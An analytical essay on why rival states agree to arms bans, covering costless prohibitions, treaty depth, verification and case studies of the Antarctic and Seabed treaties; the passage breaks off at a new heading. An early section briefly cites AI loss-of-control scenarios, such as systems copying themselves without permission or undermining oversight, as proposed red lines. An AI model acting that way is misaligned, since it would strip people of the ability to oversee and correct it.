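# Why rival states agree only to prohibitions that cost them nothing militarily

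## What does it mean for a prohibition to cost nothing militarily?

Arms control is cooperation between states, often hostile ones, to restrain their own armed forces. *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen, 2009) defines it as "any agreement among states to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential". Some of these agreements are outright prohibitions. Sceptics have long complained that rival states prohibit only what neither of them planned to build or do, so the treaty merely records restraint that would have happened anyway. They could say the same of the understandings on artificial intelligence (AI) that the United States and China have reached since 2024. How far the complaint is true depends on what it means for a ban to cost nothing.

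Two agreements of the 1980s differ greatly in what they required militaries to give up. The *Protocol on Non-detectable Fragments (Protocol I to the 1980 Convention)*, concluded in October 1980, is a single sentence forbidding the use of any weapon that injures mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* gives small pieces of glass and plastic as examples. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) explains that glass in a wound adds injury beyond what it takes to disable a soldier, because surgeons have trouble removing what an X-ray does not show. A military would be unlikely to miss such a weapon. In 1987, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they destroyed missiles they had already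 deployed. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) places this treaty among the deeper arms agreements, meaning those that make states depart further from what they would have done without a treaty.

In arms control, Scharre and Lamberth distinguish bans, which forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile a weapon, from limits on its numbers and rules on how armies use it in war. Here, a prohibition is any rule against having or doing something at all, which includes the fragments protocol even though it covers only use. A *costless prohibition* is one that does not require a state to give up any capability or conduct it would otherwise have pursued for military advantage.

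Verification is how each party checks that the others comply. According to Chayes (2006), it reassures parties that fear others are cheating and deters those that might cheat. It need not involve inspectors, since governments sometimes rely on their own intelligence services. The convention to which the fragments protocol belongs has no verification mechanism, presumably because nobody stands to gain much by breaking the protocol. Where a ban does need inspections, they can have a military cost of their own. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the openness that reassures a rival may also expose weak points in a state's forces, so a ban on a worthless weapon could still have a high military cost if it let foreign inspectors into valuable bases.

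In the debate about AI, a *red line* is an AI behaviour or use that people ask states to prohibit outright, such as an AI system copying itself onto new computers without human permission. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment on which experts from more than 30 countries advised, uses *loss of control* for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The report concentrates on systems that actively undermine oversight, and leaves aside the slower kind of loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for too many decisions. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

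A ban on an outcome nobody wants may still restrict things that somebody wants. Presumably no government wants to lose control of its AI, so a ban on losing control looks rather like the ban on glass fragments. But Bengio and colleagues also write that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, especially if they think others are not adopting comparable measures.

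### Four meanings of "costless"

A ban can be called costless in four different situations, which some arithmetic helps to distinguish. Suppose that each of two rivals can build a weapon for 1 unit of money and effort. A state that has the weapon alone gains an advantage of *a* units, and its rival loses the same amount. If both have it, the advantages cancel. Whenever *a* is greater than 1, a state does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival abstains, building yields *a* − 1 instead of 0, and if the rival builds, it yields −1 instead of −*a*.

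In some cases neither side wants the capability. Then *a* is below 1, nobody builds, and a ban takes nothing away. The fragments protocol is a clear example. A good test is whether a state would go without the weapon even if its rival kept it. The American government has claimed to pass this test in a larger case, that of chemical and biological weapons. According to Larsen, it decided that these weapons would not enhance its security even if other states still possessed them. That judgement covered only American needs, and a ban that takes nothing from one signatory can still weaken another.

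Or both sides may want the weapon, but equal restraint leaves the balance between them unchanged. Let *a* be 3. A state that builds alone ends at +2 and its rival at −3, so each has reason to build. If both build, each ends at −1, which is worse than the 0 they would get if neither built. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) lists arms levels among the subjects scholars have applied it to. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 is a rough example, although it set limits and banned little outright. Downs and colleagues put its cuts at about 30 percent of the strategic delivery vehicles it covered and 40 percent of the warheads. As long as both governments complied, neither needed to fall behind. But each gave up weapons with military value and could have gained by secretly keeping some, so verification matters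 much more for this kind of agreement than for glass bullets. The balance also stays the same only if the weapon matters about equally to both sides, which is often not the case.

A third possibility is that the ban saves states more than they give up. Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, points out that states that outlaw a technology together spend less on research, production, deployment, operations and maintenance. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of arms control theory, made lower costs one of arms control's three aims, along with making war less likely and making it less violent if it came. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an example, though it was again a set of limits more than a ban. Scharre and Lamberth write that a primary motive of its signatories was to avoid a costly naval race. Such a treaty might save money overall, but it probably still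 required navies to give up something of military value. The later conduct of some signatories suggests that the ships had kept that value. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

Finally, the cost may be real but not yet visible because the technology is immature. In terms of the arithmetic, nobody knows *a* when states sign. Early in the twentieth century, when aircraft could do little, states tried to limit bombing from the air. Scharre and Lamberth write that states held back at first in wartime, but that the restraint did not last once they found how hard the limits were to keep in practice. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) describes a class of rules that attracted agreement at first and proved inadequate in armed conflict. Its epigraph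 comes from the American naval officer Alfred Mahan, who remarked at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 that people had always called new weapons barbarous and had eventually adopted them.

Only a ban on a weapon that the signatories don't want is costless without qualification. A ban on an immature technology may be costless when states sign it but not later. When an agreement restrains rivals equally or yields them a net saving, they give up something they would otherwise have pursued for advantage. A sceptic who calls such an agreement costless therefore concedes that it changed behaviour, and is describing arms control rather than criticising it. Jervis thought it almost trivial to note that arms control is possible because the superpowers had common as well as conflicting interests, even in the military arena. If "costless" covered every agreement that serves both sides, all voluntary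 treaties would be costless and the complaint would have no content.

### The baseline problem

Anyone who calls a ban costless claims to know what a state would have done without it. This *baseline* can't be observed directly. Downs and colleagues propose two substitutes, which they admit are crude: the situation when the states signed, or a projection of the yearly rate of change before that. The two can give different answers about the same treaty. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, has been adding 10 a year, and signs a treaty that caps it at 120. Compared with what the state had at signing, the cap requires no cuts and leaves room for 20 more missiles. But if the state would have kept adding 10 a year, the cap begins to bind after two years, and after five the state has 30 fewer missiles than it would have had.

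Both methods fail for a weapon that does not exist yet. The count is zero before and after the treaty, whether the ban stopped a major programme or nothing at all. One then has to find out what the planners intended, but governments keep military plans secret, often for decades. Public statements are a poor guide, because governments have reason to exaggerate what they gave up if they want credit for restraint, or to deny that they ever had a plan if they want to look peaceful.

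Negotiations can also change military plans. A general staff might study a new weapon, then shelve the study once diplomats open talks on banning it, because it sees no point in paying for something that will soon be illegal. The prospect of the ban ended the programme, but if the states sign three years later, a historian will find no active programme at the time of signing and may conclude that the ban forbade only what nobody planned to do. This error makes treaties seem to have restrained states less than they did. The opposite error can arise when a government starts or advertises a programme it hardly wants in order to trade it away in the talks. A careful baseline therefore has to start before either side expected serious talks and include some record of why a programme ended as well as when.

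The baseline can also shift for political reasons. Downs and colleagues discuss the INF Treaty and START, which seem to have required large changes when compared with either the status quo or the trend. They object that both comparisons rely on the conduct of a Soviet political system that no longer exists, and that one would not judge what NATO achieved by comparing Germany's wartime behaviour with its behaviour afterwards. A Soviet government that had already turned away from confrontation might have cut its missiles without a treaty. The objection seems stronger for START, which the two governments signed a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty, which came four years earlier. But calling even the INF Treaty militarily costly depends on an assumption about what Moscow would have done without it.

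### A strong claim and a weak one

The sceptics' strongest claim is that rivals accept *only* prohibitions that cost them nothing militarily. The strategist Colin Gray came close to this in *House of Cards* (1992), where he reviewed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the strategic nuclear talks from 1969 on, and argued that arms control agreements must be either impossible or unimportant. Bauer reports the same idea as the arms control paradox of "hard realists": arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can have it. Roberts notes that opponents of arms control have cited Fred Iklé in support of this argument because he once asked what a state would do after it detected a violation. Roberts finds this somewhat ironic because Iklé later headed the American government's arms control agency.

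Gray's thesis overlaps with the claim about costless bans, but his concerns relations between states, while the claim concerns the content of what they sign. He held that the success or failure of arms limitation merely reflects the state of political relations. Suppose that two rivals on improving terms agree to scrap a missile that both their armies value. That would count against the strong form of the claim about costless bans, but Gray could reply that the treaty merely reflected the improvement in relations.

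One sound counterexample would refute the strong form. In it, states still preparing for a possible war with each other would have banned something that at least one of them had or was pursuing for military advantage, and actually given it up. The evidence that they valued it must come from budgets, deployments, exercises or war plans, not from the fact that they signed. Otherwise a sceptic can always argue that states that signed cannot have wanted the weapon much, and no evidence could count against the claim.

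The weak form of the claim is that rivals accept militarily costless bans far more often than costly ones. Scharre and Lamberth hold a similar view. They write that most successful bans are on weapons that are not particularly effective, but they call it oversimplified to say that a ban can never work on a weapon with military value. They read both Watts and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof as treating a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether arms control succeeds.

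A single counterexample does not refute the weak form, which claims only that rivals accept costless bans at a higher rate than costly ones. A list of signed treaties cannot show those rates because it leaves out the proposals that rivals rejected. Suppose that over a century governments proposed 20 costless bans and 200 costly ones to their rivals, who accepted 10 of each. Half of the signed bans would be costly, but the acceptance rates would be 50 percent for costless bans and 5 percent for costly ones, as the weak form predicts. Conversely, a record in which nine out of ten signed bans were costless would be little evidence for the weak form if nine out of ten proposals had been costless too. Refuting the weak form would require showing that rivals accepted costly proposals about as often as costless ones, and even a complete list of proposals would be a biased sample. Downs and colleagues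 argue that states rarely put much time and effort into negotiating agreements that the parties would continually violate, so many of the costliest bans were probably never proposed.

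## Why would rivals choose the bans that bind them least?

Governments write their own treaties and can choose to write easy ones. Downs and colleagues explain the consequences with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But she hasn't considered that musicians who seldom rehearse can avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn, which is easier than Mahler or Stravinsky.

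Downs and colleagues criticize a group of scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states generally keep their treaties although hardly anyone threatens to punish violations. These scholars inferred that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues suspect a *selection effect*, in which states avoid signing the treaties they would want to break, so signed treaties are not a fair sample of the possible ones.

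A treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it departs from what states would have done anyway, corresponds to musical difficulty. Downs and colleagues would rather measure the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures, but it is hard to say what perfect cooperation would yield. They instead judge depth by what the treaty requires, so a demanding treaty that everyone breaks still counts as deep. A ban on a weapon nobody wants has no depth, but a treaty that made armies destroy obsolete shells they would otherwise have left in storage would have some, without weakening them militarily.

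### Why deep bans tempt states to cheat

Downs and colleagues model two states that trade with each other. Without a treaty, each would charge a 100 percent tariff. Cutting tariffs together is a prisoners' dilemma, so each state complies only because its partner would respond to a violation by suspending the treaty for some time. The *discount factor* is 0.95, meaning a state values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit now.

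In the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the partner would suspend it for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts require longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even if a single violation ended the treaty for good, no cut of more than 37.19 percent would hold. The existence of a limit matters more than the exact figure, which depends on the model's payoffs and is not an estimate for real trade. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation, regardless of how much the violation hurt the other side.

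A hypothetical agreement between two rivals to ban a class of missiles works the same way. The ban's depth, *d*, runs from 0, if it covers only missiles that neither state would have built, to 1, if it abolishes the whole class. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10*d* a year to each state, because it saves money and makes war less likely, and a state that cheats gains 80*d*² once, before its rival can respond. The gain from cheating rises with the square of *d* because a few extra missiles matter little when both sides still have hundreds, but might matter enormously when the other side has none.

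Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the rival responds to any violation by ending the treaty permanently. The cheater then loses 10*d* a year, starting the following year. The present value of that loss is 10*d* × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 40*d*. The ban holds only if 80*d*² ≤ 40*d*, so *d* can be at most 0.5.

| Depth *d* | Yearly gain from restraint | One-time gain from cheating | Future gains lost if the treaty ends |
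|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 45 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 40 |

If the rival would detect cheating only half the time, the expected loss falls to 20*d* and the deepest ban that holds has a depth of 0.25. Weak punishment also lowers this limit. If the rival always detects cheating but would suspend the treaty for only one year, the expected loss is 8*d* and the deepest ban that holds has a depth of 0.1.

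Both states in this example would prefer the complete ban, which would give each of them 10 a year, compared with 2.5 from the deepest ban they can sustain when half of all cheating goes undetected. They sign the weaker ban because neither could trust the other to keep the complete one. A sceptic who looked only at the treaty might wrongly conclude that they never wanted to give up much.

The result depends on how quickly the gain from cheating grows as a ban deepens. If cheating gained a state 30*d* instead of 80*d*², a ban of any depth, even a complete one, would hold under permanent retaliation. If it gained 80*d*, no ban that forbade anything would hold. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), give a reason to expect the gain to rise steeply for nuclear weapons. They argue that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of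 zero, because cheating on a limit of zero would shift the balance of power more.

Downs and colleagues expect deeper treaties to come with stronger enforcement, and they find this pattern in trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, governments used its sanctions only once. When they later agreed to remove many of the worst trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings take effect unless the members unanimously reject them. But many of these trading partners were allies, and military rivals have no comparable court. Downs and colleagues found few deep agreements when they surveyed American arms control since 1945.

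### Do states cheat on purpose?

All of this assumes that governments calculate whether to cheat. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993), leading members of the managerial school, doubt that governments usually do. They admit that nobody can prove statistically either that states tend to keep their treaties or that states break them whenever it suits them. It is unclear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

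Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties because they think this assumption is more useful for improving compliance. Officials don't have time to recalculate the merits of every treaty, and bureaucracies follow rules by routine, so anyone who proposes an open violation has a lot of persuading to do. When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes mostly blame vague treaty language, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes outside their control. If that is right, clearer rules and practical help should improve compliance more than threats would.

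They also accept, as a sceptic would, that states need not sign treaties that go against their interests, but they think officials partly work out those interests while they negotiate. In the United States, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and several other bodies normally help form the position on arms control. Negotiations might convince a government that it can do without a weapon it used to want, which is another way they can make a ban seem to require no military sacrifice by the time of signing.

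A treaty can be useless even when states comply with it. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that the whale population crashed while governments complied fully with international whaling quotas, because the quotas were too high. Downs and colleagues look at violations instead, because they expect selection to distort these less. They grant that the Washington Naval Treaty left terms such as "naval base" undefined, which created real confusion about what Japan could build on its Pacific islands. But vague wording can't explain why the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced.

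The two schools also disagree about oil tankers. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were far above the limit. Governments then began to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists count this as a success for transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both probably mattered, because detention is only a threat if someone can spot the violation.

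Downs and colleagues offer these cases as counterexamples and don't claim they are typical. They also concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Still, their account of deliberate cheating seems most convincing for military rivals, since a secret violation could help a state win a war. Accidental violations are also a problem for rivals, because a suspicious government may not believe they were accidental.

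### Bargaining over who gives up more

Rivals have to agree on the terms of a ban before they can enforce it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon models bargaining and enforcement as two linked stages. Two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers a different one and can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. They then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which either can break the deal.

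States that care more about the future are easier to hold to a treaty, because they have more to lose if it collapses. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for a long time. In one of Fearon's examples, each state values its preferred deal 20 percent more than the alternative, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest version of the bargaining, they reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average delay is one year. By his formula, halving the discount rate to 5 percent doubles the average delay to two years.

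A ban on a worthless weapon mostly avoids this problem. Fearon's model implies that states have little reason to hold out for better terms when the possible deals are worth nearly the same to them, and two versions of a ban on glass bullets differ little in military value.

The prospect of enforcement also affects whether states bargain seriously. If they think they couldn't enforce any deal, Fearon writes, they may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Researchers who study serious negotiations will therefore mostly see cases where the parties thought they could handle cheating, and may wrongly conclude that cheating is a minor worry. Some shallow agreements may also exist *because* the weapon is valuable, since governments that can't enforce a real ban on it might sign a vague declaration instead.

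Some scholars argue that rivals also refuse good deals for fear of *relative gains*, that is, that the other side would gain more and use the difference against them. Suppose a ban is worth 5 to one state and 8 to its rival, and the rival could later use its extra strength to extract concessions worth 6. The first state would end up at −1, so it should refuse. Often the two states could fix this by dividing the benefits differently. Fearon reserves the term "relative gains" for cases where no division works because the stronger state cannot commit to not exploiting its advantage. He finds little evidence that this fear has blocked trade deals. It seems likelier to matter in arms control, where an unequal deal directly changes military strength. Neither side has this reason to refuse a ban that leaves everyone's forces unchanged.

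### What inspectors see

Better detection would allow deeper bans, but inspectors may also see things unrelated to the treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the second would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Suppose a ban holds only if inspectors would catch at least 70 percent of violations, but any inspection catching more than 50 percent would also expose the inspected state's air defences. Then no inspection regime is acceptable to both sides.

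Some bans need no inspectors because spies and satellites are enough. Coe and Vaynman show that such a ban can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here *k* is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, λ is its chance of success in one period, and τ is the chance that foreign intelligence detects a failed attempt. *W* is the cheater's expected payoff from a conflict once it has the weapon, *V* is its payoff if its rival catches and punishes it, and δ is the discount factor. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. On the left, *S* is the total value the deal creates for the two states, and so the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if the attempt fails and foreign intelligence detects it, or if the attempt succeeds, because a newly armed state has a strong incentive to reveal its strength.

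Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The missile example, by contrast, has a ceiling of 0.5 even with perfect detection. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman assume a state can't arm much before its rival notices and reacts, whereas the cheater in the missile example collects its whole gain before the rival reacts. So perfect inspection may not be enough for weapons that a state can build or deploy very quickly.

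Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three settings, including Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but American intelligence could not confirm this from outside, so only very intrusive inspections would have reassured Washington. The United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the security office that both hid weapons programmes and guarded him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. That is hard to know, since the American government, already trying to remove Saddam, might have continued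 after learning that he had no such weapons.

A second case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear about any new battleship, even without inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, but Britain resisted them. British officials feared inspectors would discover how few war supplies Britain had and give France reason to doubt Britain's promise of help against Germany.

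Governments may have been too confident that they could catch cheating on warship limits. Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, argues that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman's theory may therefore better explain which treaties governments were willing to sign than whether they could catch cheating.

The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded a few years later in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. The intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated were harder to monitor because they were small and mobile. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but eventually realised that it could not accept them itself, since Soviet inspectors would have seen its stealth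 technology. The negotiators of 1985 to 1987 found a narrower method that gave inspectors access to only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet leaders came to think their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some very large arms races, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the problem caused.

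### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Some weapons need more intrusive inspections than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes much of the difference to how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to get closer when the uses look alike, and this close access reveals more about a state's other forces and industries if the technology is widely used.

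A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so states need inspectors to check which it is doing. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft, and many states have accepted inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time. Five had both problems, which they call a "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern fits their theory, although there are only five cases and the classification involves judgement.

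The superpowers held three rounds of talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 but failed to reach an agreement, although both saw a danger in an arms race. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian, and American negotiators struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might disclose too much. Some scholars put more weight on the collapse of détente and renewed fears about the nuclear balance than on these problems.

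Coe and Vaynman explain SALT I by better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe think a change in the missiles themselves mattered more. In the 1960s, military missiles and civilian space rockets used similar launch pads, but the military ones later moved into underground silos and became easy to recognise. The explanations are compatible, since better cameras and more distinctive missiles would both have helped.

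Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone as well, because military and civilian systems would look alike from outside, and inspectors who examined their inner workings might learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest that states may do better to regulate the use of such technologies than to limit their possession, but a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

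### Unwanted weapons and unverifiable bans

Rivals may fail to ban a weapon that both would give up, because neither can check on the other. The claim that rivals ban only weapons of little military value leaves this out, since it explains which treaties exist by military value alone. If two rivals have no treaty on armed drones, at least one may think its drones are too useful to give up, or both may want a ban but not see how to verify it. A nearly useless weapon may remain unbanned because nobody has bothered to propose a treaty.

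In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman specify that, without a deal, a state would arm if and only if the cost of an attempt is less than its chance of success multiplied by the discounted value of success. If an attempt costs 1 unit and succeeds one time in ten, the weapon must be worth more than 10 units to justify arming, even without discounting. A state that values it less will not build it with or without a treaty, so no inspections are needed. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside as uninteresting, but it is the case of the costless ban. Their theory may therefore explain why treaties on valuable weapons are missing, but not why states sign bans on worthless ones.

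Vaynman and Volpe take a similar precaution by leaving out supporting technologies such as propulsion and communications, most of which would be hard to inspect and which no arms treaty limits. States would gain little from mutual restraint in these technologies, so the lack of treaties is poor evidence that verification was the obstacle, even though including them would have seemed to strengthen the theory.

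A more valuable weapon makes cheating more tempting and so requires better monitoring. Both explanations therefore predict few treaties on valuable weapons that are hard to monitor, but they differ on valuable weapons that are easy to monitor. The strong form of the sceptics' claim predicts no bans on these either, whereas Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that states can make a deal. The interwar powers valued both battleships and aircraft but limited only battleships, which spies could count. This favours Coe and Vaynman's theory, although these were limits and not bans, and the powers may not have valued the two weapons equally.

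Governments can also use verification as an excuse. A government that wants to keep a weapon can call a ban unverifiable, or demand inspections that it knows its rival will refuse. The Reagan administration's 1984 report to Congress on anti-satellite weapons is therefore weak evidence that verification was difficult, because it was a public explanation of the administration's own policy. The Carter administration's internal records are more convincing. Its official policy was to seek a verifiable ban, but senior officials acknowledged in a private meeting that verification would be extremely difficult.

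## Which past bans forbade what nobody planned to do?

Downs and colleagues searched for deep agreements in American arms control, starting with a list of the arms control agreements the United States had signed since 1945. The list has more than 70 entries, from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to several agreements of January 1993, and many limit no weapons. One, from June 1992, is about armoured blankets, and four are about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments kept improving.

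Downs and colleagues identify three weapons restrictions that let the superpowers carry on as before: the Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971. They write that neither superpower, when it signed, had cost-effective plans for a major weapons system in these places or a strategic mission that seemed to need one. Engineers may still have sketched weapons too expensive to be worth building. Downs and colleagues cite no planning documents for their claim, which would be particularly hard to check for the Soviet Union.

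The legal scholar David Koplow describes the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties as essentially geographic limits. They restrict where states may put weapons but not which weapons they may own, so a government could sign both without scrapping any missiles.

### Antarctica

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent. The Outer Space Treaty later repeated this language almost word for word, according to *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Armed forces may still send people and equipment to support science and logistics, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes. The Federation of American Scientists traces the treaty to the premise that it is easier to keep weapons out of a place than to remove them later.

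Some signatories worried that somebody might arm the continent. Seven of them claimed parts of Antarctica, and the treaty froze those claims. According to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by the American think tank CSIS, the seven insisted on the articles that keep the continent peaceful because they feared a threat to their homelands from land they claimed but could not administer. Their fear isn't evidence that any country planned a base there, but it shows that a ban can be useful to a state that gives up nothing under it. Australia and Chile, for example, gained some assurance about what others would do.

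The treaty may also have made its members give up slightly more than the sceptics suppose. *Pax Antarctica*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, credits it with letting countries reduce their costs and avoid conflict, and adds that military interest in Antarctica has diminished, which implies that there once was some. Britain, Argentina and Chile have overlapping claims. If they would otherwise have paid for garrisons to back up those claims, the treaty made them give up something they would have pursued, even though they were better off without it. The case that the ban required no sacrifice is much stronger for the two superpowers.

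Members of the Antarctic Treaty may inspect one another's stations and ships. According to the Wilson Center, one argument for joining was that the United States would gain practical experience of inspections. Another was that the country would lose credibility if it rejected this treaty while calling for verified arms control elsewhere.

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states accept inspection more readily when inspectors would see nothing else of military value, but not simply because they don't want to break the ban. Both conditions held in Antarctica, where research stations are far from any missile silo or bomber factory. American officials could therefore gain only limited experience there. Antarctic inspectors could practise arriving and writing reports, but they never had to examine a banned weapon without learning the secrets of a permitted one, which was the hard part of later nuclear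 agreements.

### The ocean floor

In the 1960s, advances in oceanography raised fears that states would build military installations on the seabed. The resulting treaty forbids them to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction there beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. American documents from the start of the negotiations show how diplomats chose this subject over more important ones.

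In March 1969, disarmament talks were about to resume in Geneva. The agenda, set out in a briefing paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976*, gave priority to measures for ending the nuclear arms race. These included an end to producing fissile material for weapons and a ban on all nuclear tests, which would have stopped the underground tests that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still allowed. The seabed came under "Other Collateral Measures". But Gerard Smith, who headed the American government's arms control agency, wrote in a secret memorandum that the seabed was the only item that "appears to be negotiable", and he asked for authority to propose a specific ban.

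Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* quotes President Nixon's message to the American delegation, which said that a seabed treaty would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start." The United Nations General Assembly approved the text in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. By contrast, a comprehensive test ban did not open for signature until 1996, and governments have never agreed to stop producing fissile material for weapons.

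The Geneva agenda includes proposals that failed, which a list of signed treaties would leave out. The one proposal that succeeded threatened the fewest military programmes, as would be expected if the weak form of the sceptics' claim were true. But this is only one agenda, and the two priority measures would have been harder to verify, so they may have failed partly for that reason.

The bargaining over the seabed is better evidence, because the two sides disagreed about how much to ban. The Arms Control Association reports that the Soviet draft would have banned all military activity on the seabed beyond 12 miles, while the American draft banned only weapons of mass destruction, beyond 3 miles. The United States refused the wider ban because it considered submarine systems and other technologies vital to its defence. The final treaty adopted the Soviet limit of 12 miles but, like the American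 draft, banned only weapons of mass destruction. It did not cover missile submarines, because their weapons are not fixed to the seabed. Washington thus accepted a ban that affected no major weapons system after rejecting one that would have affected equipment it relied on. Moscow may have asked for more partly because the wider ban would have hurt the Americans more.

According to the State Department, US officials at a National Security Council meeting in March 1969 disagreed even about the narrow ban, including which weapons it should prohibit, how wide the coastal zone should be and whether inspection was feasible. A memorandum the following month to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recorded general agreement that if the United States decided to propose a treaty, it should do so as soon as it had consulted its allies. The aim was to strengthen its position in Geneva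 and stop a UN committee from taking over the issue.

In a paper from the same month, also in the State Department collection, an official noted that the United States was separately negotiating for a 12-mile territorial sea with rights of passage through straits, and that success was very important to the Defense Department. The width of the coastal zone could therefore matter to the navy even if it didn't want to put a missile on the ocean floor. All this suggests that Washington treated the seabed ban mainly as a diplomatic question, though some branch of the armed forces may still have studied a seabed missile.

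Unlike the members of the Antarctic Treaty, the parties to the Seabed Treaty agreed to check compliance by their own means. Inspecting the ocean floor is difficult, and the United States had things at sea that it wanted to protect. Parties that suspect a violation can turn to the UN Security Council. Scharre and Lamberth note the same arrangement in the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, which restricts states from manipulating the natural environment as a weapon. States give up little by granting a right to complain, but its presence doesn't show that they gave up nothing by accepting the ban. The Biological Weapons Convention includes the same right, although it forbids weapons that states had actually built.

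### What the SALT agreements left free

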